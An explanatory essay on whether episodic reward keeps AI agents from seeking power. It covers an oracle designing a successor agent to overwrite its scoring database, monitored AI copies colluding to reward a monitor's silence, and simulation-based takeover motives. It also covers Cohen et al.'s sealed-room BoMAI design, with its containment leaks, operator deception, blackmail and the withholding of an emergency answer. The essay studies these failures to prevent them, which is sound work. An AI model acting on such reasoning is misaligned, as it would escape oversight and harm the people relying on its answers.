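# Episodic reward, pre-commitment and the creation of more capable agents

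## What is the problem with an agent that is rewarded one episode at a time?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a number, the reward, for how well it did, and adjusting it so that it earns more. In the episodic version, training is divided into separate episodes, such as one game of chess, one conversation, or one question and its answer. Some researchers in AI safety hoped that this arrangement would also limit what a system has reason to do. The episodic-reward assumption is that an agent rewarded only for its output in the current episode gains nothing from power over the wider world or over its own future. This assumption can fail, and several of the ways it can fail involve the possibility that the agent's output might create a more capable agent.

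Suppose a company runs an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. An engineer asks it how to cut a factory's energy use, reads the answer in the afternoon, and enters a score between 0 and 1 the next morning. Each answer gets its own score, and later scores don't affect it. A good honest answer would score about 0.8. But the oracle could instead print a program that looks like an energy-management tool and is really a design for a much more powerful agent. If the engineer runs it overnight and the plan works, the new agent gets into the scoring database and enters a 1. If the plan fails, the answer scores 0. An oracle that maximizes only its expected score for this answer would therefore print the program if the plan had more than an 80% chance of working, even if it had no goals concerning the factory, the new agent or anything that happens after the score is entered.

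### Reward, episodes and myopia

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a formal version of the set-up in Arbital's *Problem*, an undated note on getting safe AI out of episodic reinforcement learning. A learner goes through a series of episodes. In each one it interacts with an unknown environment and eventually receives a real number as its reward. The yardstick is some fixed policy X, for instance the behaviour of a particular human. Write r_i(A) for the reward that learner A gets in episode i, and r_i(X) for what X would have got. The regret is then

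regret = Σ r_i(X) − Σ r_i(A)

and A is competitive with X if this gap stays small for every sequence of episodes.

The sums run over the whole series of episodes, so the learner's goal under this definition is a high total. The definition doesn't require the learner to treat the episodes separately. Most of the trouble in this subject comes from Christiano's extra assumption that the learner maximises its performance in each episode independently, which he calls "apparently optimistic".

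For the safety question, the useful definition of an episode is a bounded stretch of interaction after which no further reward counts for the choices made in it. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode similarly, as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. By that definition, an episode need not match a single transcript. If developers train a system to check its own work for mistakes and reward the checking separately, the checking is its own episode. Work from many transcripts can also feed into one shared reward, which makes all of it one episode.

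A myopic agent gives no weight to reward after the current step or episode. The standard formula for what a learner is after at time t is the return,

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. With γ = 0 only r_t is left, and *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post on this kind of agent, uses the term "time-limited myopic" for that case. An agent can also be myopic about episodes without being myopic about steps. A chess program that gives up its queen to win twenty moves later is looking well ahead, but it may still put no weight at all on the next game.

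A reward-maximising agent chooses whatever it expects to bring it the most reward, whether or not its designers intended this. This is an idealisation, since training on reward doesn't guarantee an agent that seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. In a reward-maximising agent, the two are the same.

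A successor agent is a new agent, usually with more computation, that exists because of an earlier agent's output. A capable system could plausibly make one. Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, argues that if people can design reinforcement learning agents, then an artificial general intelligence should be able to as well, and he asks whether some environment would reward agents for doing it. The oracle's scoring scheme is unintentionally such an environment, because it gives agent design a score of 1.

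### Why episodes looked safe

The background worry is that power is useful for almost any goal, a claim that goes by the name of instrumental convergence. For an agent that adds up reward over an open-ended future, the natural long-run plan is to take control of whatever hands out the reward and keep everyone else away from it. Cutting the future off at the end of the episode looks like a clean way out. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) presents a design of this kind, with the agent and its operator in a sealed room, as an exception to instrumental convergence. Informally the argument goes:

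1. The agent chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode.
2. That reward is final once the episode is over.
3. Influence over the outside world, including any successor agent, arrives only after the episode is over.
4. So this influence can't change the reward that the agent cares about, and it is worth nothing to the agent.

The argument rules out only the motive of seeking influence for the sake of reward. An agent that fits all four steps is indifferent to the outside world, so it has no reason either to build a successor agent or to avoid building one. If the highest-scoring honest answer happens to do harm later, the agent will give it anyway.

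Caring only about the current episode would also rule out a good deal of deception. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception during training as giving up reward now for more reward later. The system behaves in a way it would not otherwise choose, so that training doesn't change it and it can do as it likes afterwards. An agent that doesn't care about later reward would have no reason to do this.

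### Taylor's episodic model

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early statement of the episodic model in a forum post, "Modeling the capabilities of advanced AI systems as episodic reinforcement learning". MIRI (2016) listed it among its new research that September. She proposed treating advanced systems as good episodic learners when thinking about what they will be able to do.

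A commenter asked Taylor whether the point of episodes was to keep the AI from affecting which test scenarios it would meet later, and whether this ruled out any attention to long-term consequences. She replied that short episodes supply many training examples, so statistical learning theory can put bounds on how well the system will perform. Long-term plans supply far too few examples of a plan working or failing, so they would need another approach. At least in this exchange, her reason for using episodes was to get guarantees about competence, and it had little to do with motives. The claim that episodes also remove the motive for seeking influence is separate and needs its own defence. The same commenter raised the obvious objection that if a human operator gives the reward, the AI could manipulate the operator or take control of the reward button.

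Another point in the exchange matters more for successor agents. The commenter proposed an alternative agent that chooses a policy for one planning horizon at a time, rather than one episode, and keeps its information about the state of the environment when a new horizon begins. The commenter considered this a real advantage over pure episodic learning. Taylor replied that her notion of episodic learning was broad enough to include an ever-growing history, though she thought a different formalism would probably work better in that case.

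If the state of the world carries over between episodes, that probably makes the agent more competent, but it leaves a gap in the safety argument. Whatever the agent did on Monday is still there on Tuesday, and a successor agent that somebody started on Monday is still running. Christiano mentions on Arbital that one can often separate episodes by crude means, such as resetting the learner to a suitable state between them, but this doesn't reset the engineer's computer.

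### The episode designers intend and the episode training enforces

Even without successor agents, it can be unclear where an episode ends, and designers don't settle the question by calling something an episode. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that are often confused.

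The intuitive episode, as he calls it, is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game or a chat with a user, at the end of which the designers give reward. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for not optimising. Training works by gradients, small corrections to the model's parameters, which can only reflect consequences that have already happened. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no correction can reflect anything that happened after 1 July, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long and may be far shorter.

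Carlsmith gives a small game in which the incentivized episode might differ from the one the designers have in mind. Each day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. If training pushes the agent towards giving, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Whether it does depends on the details of the training algorithm, not on what the designers call an episode. As Carlsmith understands it, ordinary policy-gradient training, which reinforces actions in proportion to the reward that followed them, teaches the agent to take the point. He thinks training may well keep to such boundaries by default, but he warns against assuming so. In language models, for example, the usual architecture gives the model an incentive, during training, to do work early in a text that helps with later predictions. Someone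 who called the prediction of a single next word-piece an "episode" would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model is never under pressure to think further ahead.

A model can also come out of training with goals that extend well beyond the incentivized episode, since the episode describes only the training pressure. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes or as many coins as possible over all time, and both goals could score equally well. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which never selected for anything a trillion years out but still produced some people who plan on that scale. The longer goal might even score better, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves more thinking for getting coins, or because the designers give short-term rewards for whatever looks good for long-run profit.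 Carlsmith still counts such goals as reaching beyond the episode, though he admits that a precise definition gets tricky here.

So a designer relying on the safety argument has to show both that training creates no pressure to influence what happens after the episode ends and that the trained agent has no goals beyond that point. *Open Problems with Myopia* also distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and warns that the training is not enough to ensure the cognition.

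### Commitments and copies

Some of the ways around the episode boundary depend on how an agent reasons about other agents, so a little decision theory is necessary.

Pre-commitment means fixing one's later action in advance, so that others can rely on it or must adapt to it. For example, a customer might order a birthday cake with a name iced on it. Once the cake is made, the customer could haggle the price down because no one else will buy it. A baker who expects this will refuse the order. By paying upfront, the customer gives up the option to haggle, so the baker accepts the order and both are better off.

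In a twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, and the two can't communicate. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 post about a language model called Kimi, uses the following payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, each gets 0.

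Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal consequences, holding everything else fixed. An outcome's probability depends on the option chosen, and CDT is distinctive in taking that dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). A CDT agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, and defecting gets the agent one more point whatever the copy does. So the agent defects, its copy does too, and both get nothing.

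Superrationality means cooperating because agents that reason alike can expect to make the same choice. Two copies will almost certainly do the same thing, so the realistic outcomes are 1 point each or nothing each, and both cooperate. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the copies also cooperate, but for a different reason. Each chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. If the copy is replaced by a predictor that studied the agent and made its move yesterday, the game becomes a version of Newcomb's problem, the standard test case in this field. A CDT agent defects because it treats yesterday's move as fixed, while an FDT agent cooperates because it treats the prediction as another output of its own procedure.

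Which of these a trained system would follow is partly an empirical question. Redwood Research argued in a further post in March 2026 that training tends to reinforce defection against a copy, and that systems that seek reward on the episode would therefore probably act as CDT recommends.

### Four ways the argument can fail

1. The successor agent acts before the reward is settled. In the factory case the answer was complete by the afternoon but the score wasn't final until morning, and the new agent used the hours in between. Nothing here requires the oracle to look past its own episode. How serious this is depends a lot on timing. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* considers an AI that receives its reward after building a single training environment, and thinks it unlikely that the AI could irreversibly disempower people in that window. An AI that treats its entire deployment as one long episode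 has much more room. The same post expects a reward-seeker to use any bug that lets it overwrite the reward going into training, even if the score in the developers' logs stays low.

2. Agents trade by commitment. Suppose one copy of a system has the job of monitoring another. The monitored copy could promise that once it has taken over it will reward the monitor for keeping quiet. Redwood Research treats this as a plausible way for monitoring to break down with sufficiently capable systems, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that agents which want only reward are often so cheap to satisfy that others can easily buy them. The difficulty is the birthday cake again: after the takeover, why pay? A trade may not even need a promise. *Open Problems with Myopia* has a game in which pressing a button gives an agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should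 press. But a superrational agent reasons that its predecessor thought exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor very likely pressed too, and it ends up at 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it very likely ends up at 0. It refrains, for the sake of its own current reward, and the next agent benefits. One reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* found an action that changes a later episode's reward very odd, given what "episode" normally means. The answer was that the example breaks the independence of episodes on purpose, because that is how hidden non-myopic behaviour comes to light.

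3. The agent may be a simulated copy. An agent has self-locating uncertainty when it can't tell which of several agents with the same observations it is. *Fitness-Seekers* passes on a speculative case from Carlsmith: a myopic AI believes that it is inside a simulation run by a future AI that has already taken over, and that the simulation is there to reward it for helping the takeover along. The reward would come within the current episode, so the AI can be as short-sighted as anyone likes and still help. Nor does it have to be sure. In a variant of the button game, pressing still gives +1 but costs 10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at, and puts probability p on being one of those later agents, expects to lose 10p by pressing. Above p = 10% it leaves the button alone.

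4. Training selects across episodes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that training favours whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that gets those same patterns selected. If selection takes several episodes into account, it can favour an agent that gives up reward in one to gain in another, and then the agent that comes out isn't myopic in the first place. Carlsmith's toy example has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, with ordinary training along the way, after which the designers keep whichever does best in the last game. Each game looks like an episode. But an agent that could sacrifice an early game to play the last one better would have an edge, and the designers would have put it there without meaning to. How big an edge is unclear, since Carlsmith expects that outer rounds of selection like this one may push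 much more weakly than the gradient updates inside them.

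## What must hold for episodic reward to remove the motive to seek influence?

The safety argument starts with an agent that cares only about the reward for its output in the current episode. Several kinds of agent fit that description, and only some of them would have no reason to seek power over the world.

### What the reward depends on

Suppose an agent has to print two whole numbers larger than 1, and gets a reward of 1 if they multiply to 91 and 0 otherwise. This reward is a fixed mathematical function of the output. Printing 7 and 13 earns a 1, and no amount of power can make 8 and 12 multiply to 91. By contrast, anyone who broke into the scoring database could change the factory oracle's reward.

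Replacing the engineer with a marking program doesn't fully solve this. The program runs on a physical machine and writes its result into memory, where something else could overwrite it. It therefore matters whether the agent is trying to maximise the value of the function or the number in memory. Its objective could be about any of three things:

- States of the world, for example that the database holds a 1 for this answer. This gives the agent a reason to influence anything that affects the database.
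- Its own experience, for example that it observes a reward of 1. Such an agent might want resources so that it could run simulations of itself having that experience.
- Its output, for example that the printed numbers have the right product. The agent compares possible outputs by the function alone, and what happens after it prints them doesn't enter the calculation.

An objective about the output is the safest of these, but "output" has to be defined carefully, as the result of the agent's program considered as a mathematical object. If it means the contents of certain memory cells, the objective is about the world again. Any goal about the world can also be disguised as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output by how well it would be expected to serve that goal. The factory oracle could score its possible answers by the database entry each would lead to, and the disguised agent design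 might still score highest. So an output's score must not depend on its consequences.

Even with a fixed reward function, an agent can have a reason to want a more capable agent. Suppose it must factor a 600-digit number and doesn't have enough computation to find the factors. If it can send a message before giving its final answer, it could persuade someone to start a successor agent with far more computation, wait for the factors to come back and then print them. With invented numbers, if the agent has a 1% chance of success alone and a 60% chance with help, the plan raises its expected reward by 0.59. This gain doesn't require the agent to look beyond the episode or anyone to tamper with the score. The help must arrive before the final output, though, so an agent that can't affect anything before it prints its one answer gains nothing this way, at least by ordinary cause and effect.

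The safety argument therefore holds only if the outside world can neither change the score before it is final nor help the agent choose its output. Shutting the agent in a sealed room would meet both conditions.

### A room that stays shut until the rewards are in

The most developed formal version of the argument is in Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They start from AIXI, Hutter's earlier mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. They argue that AIXI would eventually seize control of its own reward if it could. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is meant to be just as general without seeking that control.

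BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door, where a human operator sits with it. At each step BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator replies with a text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator judges work that no program can yet judge, such as whether a research plan is promising. A program could give the reward for simple tasks, and Cohen and colleagues don't count the operator's involvement as a safety measure.

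To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. A time limit also prevents an episode from going on forever. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. Every reward for the episode is therefore fixed before anything BoMAI printed can have an effect outside.

Unlike the factory engineer, BoMAI's operator has to score the answer before he can take it out of the room. A more capable agent outside would start work too late to change the score, and it couldn't send a better answer into the room.

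All of this requires a sealed room. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and another concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves and similar radiation. The operator enters text by blocking laser beams with his body. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues call the design elaborate but affordable for a nation or a large company, and consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's.

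They assume that information travels only by matter waves such as sound, by packets of matter, by light or by gravitational waves; that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only his body and clothes; and that he can't control any emission of massive particles that pass through glass. They consider whether someone outside could track him by the neutrinos his body blocks, but dismiss this because a person blocks about one every few years. Sound is the most serious problem, since at least one solid support has to cross the vacuum. They sketch a way to dampen vibrations in the support and mask the rest with noise, but leave the engineering unsolved. They also aim only to keep the information that gets out below a chosen number of bits. Whether a few bits could matter depends on what someone outside is prepared to do in response.

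### How BoMAI plans and learns

Each episode has m steps. Write r_{i,j} for the reward at step j of episode i, and h for everything that has happened so far. A world-model ν is a program that predicts what BoMAI will observe and what reward it will get after each action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a policy from step j onwards is

V(π, ν, h) = E[ r_{i,j} + r_{i,j+1} + … + r_{i,m−1} ]

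where E is the expected value if π chooses the actions and ν produces the results, given h. The sum stops at the last step of episode i, which makes BoMAI myopic about later episodes, though it still remembers earlier ones and learns from them.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI finds the most probable world-model given its experience and follows the policy with the highest value under that model. Using one model rather than a weighted average matters for safety because an averaging agent would always give a little weight to models in which taking over the world yields more reward. That weight could determine its choice when its other options were about equally good.

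An agent that always follows its current best plan may never discover a better one, so it has to explore. Exploration is dangerous in an agent this general. Cohen (2019), in the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, explained that the automatic exploration methods he had considered would make an agent explore too much. The agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether doing so earned a high reward.

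BoMAI instead hands over whole episodes to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator and chooses BoMAI's actions for it. The probability of this happening in a given episode is

p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

The information gain measures how much BoMAI expects its beliefs about the world and the mentor to change if the mentor takes over, and η is a constant that the designers choose. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite, so exploration has to fade fairly fast, though it need not stop. If p were 1/i in episode i, for example, the sum of the squares would be finite, and the mentor would take over about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and about 14 of the first million.

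The next two theorems say that BoMAI's predictions within an episode approach the true probabilities, both for what would happen if the mentor were acting and for what would happen if BoMAI followed its own best plan. The human-level intelligence theorem follows from these. With probability 1,

lim inf [ V(BoMAI) − V(mentor) ] ≥ 0

as the number of episodes grows, with both values taken in the true environment. Whatever margin one picks, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

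Cohen and colleagues suspect that BoMAI would do far better than its mentor, because people learn only a small part of what they could from their observations. Given enough relevant data about cancer, they think, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor knew little about it. This is conjecture, since the theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will match the mentor.

These results assume that the true environment is among BoMAI's world-models and that the mentor's true policy is among the policies it considers. One way to satisfy this is to include every computable function in both classes. BoMAI then has to simulate the entire world and a huge number of alternatives, so nobody could run it.

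### How the motive can come back through a wrong belief

The sealed room makes outside influence useless to BoMAI. But BoMAI acts on its world-model, so it also has to believe that outside influence is useless.

When the operator gives a reward, the computer stores it in a memory cell. In one world-model, the reward might be the number the operator gives, while in another it is the number the cell holds. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models correctly predict every reward BoMAI has received, so BoMAI can't use those rewards to rule either out. The models' predictions differ for a plan BoMAI has never tried, which is to trick the operator into starting a process, after he leaves, that eventually overwrites the cell. This plan has no value under the first model but may have the maximum value under the second. Building a successor agent would be an obvious way to carry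 it out.

A world-model is therefore dangerous if it says that BoMAI's actions in an episode affect something outside the room, which then affects the reward for the same episode. No such route exists in reality, but BoMAI only has to believe in one to have a motive for seeking influence. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen admits that it took him months to notice this problem. His paper with Vellambi and Hutter concludes from it that a diagram of causes and effects can have all the right arrows without guaranteeing that an agent in that situation will behave well.

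Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if it doesn't have this fault. A model's output is only a number in a calculation, so real events can't cause it in the ordinary sense, and they therefore define the term using features of the real world. A feature is anything about the state of the world that can be expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A world-model models a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, the rewards it predicts have the same probabilities as the feature. The model is benign if it models some feature that doesn't depend, by way of the outside world, on BoMAI's actions in the same episode.

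A benign model can still be wrong. For example, a model might predict a reward of 1 whenever the word "pineapple" appears on the screen. This model is benign because the feature it models is entirely inside the room. BoMAI might then print "pineapple" repeatedly, which would be useless to the operator but would give it no reason to influence anything outside the room.

### A prior that penalises large world-models

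Since experience can't rule out the memory model, Cohen and colleagues try to give it a lower prior probability than the operator model. A world-model's prior probability is the probability BoMAI gives it before seeing anything.

Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Between episodes, the machine can use a working tape of unlimited length. During an episode, while it reads actions and outputs observations and rewards, it can use only a separate tape with ℓ cells. The prior probability of a world-model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A smaller β means a harsher penalty for using space.

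A model of the true situation needs only a short tape during an episode. The contents of the room can be in only so many configurations, and nothing that happens outside during the episode can affect them, so the model can wait until the episode ends to simulate the outside world on the unlimited tape. The memory model has to output the reward for the episode before the unlimited tape unlocks, but this reward depends on what the operator does after he leaves. It therefore needs to fit its prediction of those events onto the short tape, along with everything in the room.

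Suppose this takes 10 extra cells and the two models are otherwise equally probable. The memory model then starts out 1,024 times less probable than the operator model if β = 0.5, and ten billion times less probable if β = 0.1. Further experience doesn't change this ratio as long as the two models keep making the same predictions.

The first version of the design used a different prior, and it needed four assumptions and a device that Cohen called an "amnesia antechamber". He changed the design several times after other forum users criticized it. By the time the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020, the space penalty had replaced most of these.

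*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the 2021 successor paper, fills a gap in this prior. A Turing machine can also store information in its internal states, and the earlier penalty covered only the tape. Doubling the number of states is worth one extra cell of memory, so the new measure of space is

Space = ℓ + log₂ S

where S is the number of states. The prior probability of a world-model is now proportional to β^Space / (S² N_S), where N_S is the number of Turing machines with S states. The earlier paper had left part of the prior unspecified and simply required it to represent a finite amount of uncertainty. The successor paper proves that the new prior does, which the results about exploration need.

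### The safety theorem

The safety theorem says that

lim (β → 0) P[ from some episode onwards, BoMAI's world-model is always benign ] = 1

In words, designers can bring the probability of eventual safety as close to 1 as they like by making the space penalty harsh enough. The theorem depends on the following assumptions:

1. The true environment is among the world-models. This requires that a Turing machine with a supply of random bits could simulate the world. The theorem doesn't need the matching assumption about the mentor.
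2. Any world-model that isn't benign, but is accurate enough from some episode onwards, uses more space than the true environment does. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption. "Accurate enough" means that the model's probabilities for the whole future differ from the true ones by at most some small ε, given the way BoMAI actually behaves.
3. The room works. If BoMAI's actions could affect the outside world and the effects could come back in time to change the reward, the true environment itself would fail to be benign. It can't use more space than itself, so assumption 2 would then be false.
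4. Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The proof combines two facts. First, an earlier result of Hutter's implies that BoMAI's most probable world-model eventually becomes accurate about the consequences of what BoMAI actually does. Second, with a small enough β, this model probably ends up using no more space than the true environment.

To show the second fact, Cohen and colleagues group all the models that use more space than the true model. By luck, the group's predictions could fit the data better than the true probabilities do. But the chance that they fit better by a factor of c or more infinitely often is at most 1/c. If β is small enough that the prior favours the true model over the whole group by more than 100 to 1, the chance that a model from the group ranks first infinitely often is at most 1%.

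By a late enough stage, BoMAI's world-model is accurate and uses no more space than the true environment. By assumption 2, an accurate model that isn't benign uses more space than the true environment, so BoMAI's model must be benign.

The argument depends mostly on Assumption 2. The intuition behind it is that modelling the room and part of the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. This sounds reasonable, but the assumption has to cover every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign, not only the memory model. As *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* acknowledges, some of these models may not correspond to anything recognisable in the real world, and it is hard to have any intuition about how much memory they need.

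Cohen and colleagues also looked for evidence that larger environments need larger models. They took ten simple tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that had scored above the median, and measured its memory by the number of units in its widest hidden layer. They measured the environment's size by how many numbers describe its state. Memory tended to increase with environment size, from 8 units for a pendulum described by 3 numbers to 1,600 for a difficult walking task described by 24.

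This is weak support, and the paper claims only to show that such tests are possible. Three tasks described by 6, 8 and 11 numbers all came out at exactly 64 units, which suggests that the programmers' habits had some influence. Two versions of the walking task, both described by 24 numbers, differed by a factor of four. A closer test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no existing data of that kind.

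The theorem also gives no way to work out how small β has to be, because that depends on the true environment, which nobody knows. A very harsh penalty probably has a drawback too, because BoMAI would need more evidence before it accepted a large but accurate model.

One reader of Cohen's forum post asked whether the room has to work, or whether the agent only has to believe that it does. A false belief might keep an agent harmless for a while. But the proof relies on the room working, and it would be risky to depend on a capable agent never finding the leak.

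### Before the limit

The theorem guarantees that BoMAI will be unambitious from some episode onwards. It doesn't specify which episode or rule out an attempt to take over the world before then.

Paul Christiano raised this point in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Suppose BoMAI acts on a plan to corrupt its memory because its world-model predicts that the plan will increase its reward. If the model is wrong, its prediction fails and the model becomes less probable. That can happen only finitely many times, so after some episode it never happens again. Christiano concluded that the theorem might hold even without the mechanism for making memory models less probable. An agent could reach the safe limit by trying the dangerous plans and learning that they don't work. That would be fine in a simulation that can be reset, but in the real world a single successful takeover would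 end the series of episodes.

Cohen replied that he had designed BoMAI to become safe without having to behave dangerously first. Its beliefs about untried plans were meant to become harmless without BoMAI ever testing them. Christiano accepted that this was the aim, but he thought the theorem established something weaker, and he suspected that many other things could cause the same trouble as memory. They were discussing the early version of the design. The space penalty pursues Cohen's aim better, but the theorem still has the same form, and Christiano's complaint about what it leaves out still applies.

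For the period before the limit, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens. The mentor can teach it this repeatedly during the episodes he controls. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn about the door long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans involving that world. They call this argument hand-waving themselves. It is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge of the world, but would be much less plausible for a system that had already read a large part of the internet before its first episode in the room.

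Cohen also considered putting the mentor in charge of a large number of episodes at the start. In the version he was discussing, this could get BoMAI past one of the dangerous stages, but there would still be a later period when its world-model might not be accurate enough. He argued that in that period BoMAI, like a self-driving car, would be dangerous only if it were confused, and he couldn't think of a plausible world-model that would cause a disaster. He added that his failure to think of one shouldn't count for much, given how long he had taken to notice the memory problem.

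BoMAI is also impractical to build, because its planning method compares every possible sequence of actions in an episode, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the episode's length. Christiano doubted that BoMAI would be smarter than an equally enormous group of humans, who could divide up the same search or do something cleverer. He also argued that an algorithm's behaviour in the limit is a poor guide to practical systems if the algorithm becomes safe only where it is hopelessly uncompetitive. Cohen expected practical versions to replace the exhaustive search with something faster, and agreed that someone would have to check whether each replacement preserved the safety result. He thought the most likely problem was that an approximation would let unwanted goal-seeking processes arise inside the system.

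Cohen's largest prize for criticism, $120, went to another commenter, Wei Dai, who objected that a short program might accurately predict BoMAI's observations by simulating aliens who were predicting them.

### Influence inside the room

If the theorem's assumptions hold, BoMAI has no reward-based motive to influence the outside world. It still has a motive to influence the operator, because he decides the reward. The answer that earns the most reward is the one he finds most convincing, and this will be the correct one only if he is good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

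The door can make this worse, because BoMAI gets 0 for the rest of the episode if the operator leaves. In the same comment thread, Wei Dai imagined asking BoMAI whether certain symptoms need emergency treatment. If BoMAI correctly answers yes, the operator will rush out, so it says no to avoid losing reward. Cohen accepted that BoMAI can do only tasks whose results an operator can score without leaving the room. An answer that sounds right to the operator meets that condition, but the true answer to a hard question may not. Dai also objected to calling such an agent benign when it might hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward. The revised paper used "unambitious" for the agent and kept "benign" for world-models.

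Cohen and colleagues consider deception manageable because the people outside can find the mistake and try again. If an answer turns out to be faulty, a team can go in with a better understanding of the question and hear a new proposal. In the next episode, they ask BoMAI for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Each round should make the team harder to fool. This works only if acting on a bad answer never does irreparable damage, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

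They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call the threat off afterwards. They answer that BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves, so it would hardly be credible. That seems right for a threat he recognises, but less reassuring if he could carry out part of the plan unknowingly.

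*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* proposes two variants that aim for correct answers. In one, two agents debate in the sealed room. The operator asks a yes-or-no question, and one agent earns reward if he decides on yes, the other if he decides on no. Both lose if the door opens before the debate is over. The hope is that a clever opponent will make a wrong argument harder to defend. Without the room, either agent would have a reason to gain power and settle the debate in its own favour.

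The other variant replaces the operator's reward with a test of whether BoMAI has taught him anything. At the end of the episode, he reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability c he gives it. When the outcome is known, BoMAI scores log c if the event happened and log(1 − c) if it didn't, so it does best by making the operator a good forecaster. The outcome becomes known after the door has opened, which would normally give BoMAI a reason to interfere with the outcome. To prevent this, BoMAI predicts the record of outcomes as a sequence that its own actions can't affect.

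An earlier sketch of this idea in Cohen's forum post shows how easily such a test can go wrong. If the events were proposed medical treatments and the scoring rule was too simple, BoMAI might tell the operator to predict that none of them will work, since most don't. If the events had nothing to do with the question, it might ignore a request about cancer and teach the operator economics, because he had more to learn there. The room is necessary even with a good choice of events. Without it, according to the 2021 paper, the agent would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with an agent that was better at prediction.

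## How can making a more capable agent pay off before the episode ends?

Without a sealed room like BoMAI's, people can act on an answer before its score is final. The factory oracle's plan relied on this. Each event in it would cause the next, so even a CDT agent has a reason to start the plan.

The oracle only has to write a program that, on a larger computer, could work out how to break into the scoring database. That may be far easier than working it out itself, just as someone who plays chess badly can write a program that beats grandmasters.

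### Working or building

A simple model with invented numbers shows when building a successor agent is worth the trouble. An episode has m steps, and honest work earns h per step, so a full episode of honest work earns mh. Alternatively, the agent can spend the first k steps building a successor, for no reward. With probability p the successor works, and the agent then gets 1 for each of the m − k remaining steps. Otherwise it gets 0. Building pays when

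p(m − k) > mh

If p is no larger than h, this never happens, however long the episode lasts. If p is larger, the condition becomes

m > pk / (p − h)

Take h = 0.7, k = 2 and p = 0.9. The threshold is 1.8 / 0.2 = 9 steps.

| Steps in the episode | Expected reward from honest work | Expected reward from building |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 70.0 | 88.2 |

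Building takes a fixed number of steps, while the benefit grows with every step that remains. A more capable agent would probably build faster and fail less often, which would lower the threshold. With k = 1 and p = 0.99, the threshold is about 3.4 steps. An episode length that was safe for one model might therefore not be safe for its replacement.

Raising the reward for honest work has the opposite effect. At h = 0.8 the threshold doubles to 18 steps, and at h = 0.9 the incentive disappears. This remedy depends on a hard maximum for the reward. If the successor could enter a reward of 1,000 instead of 1, a high reward for honest work would make little difference.

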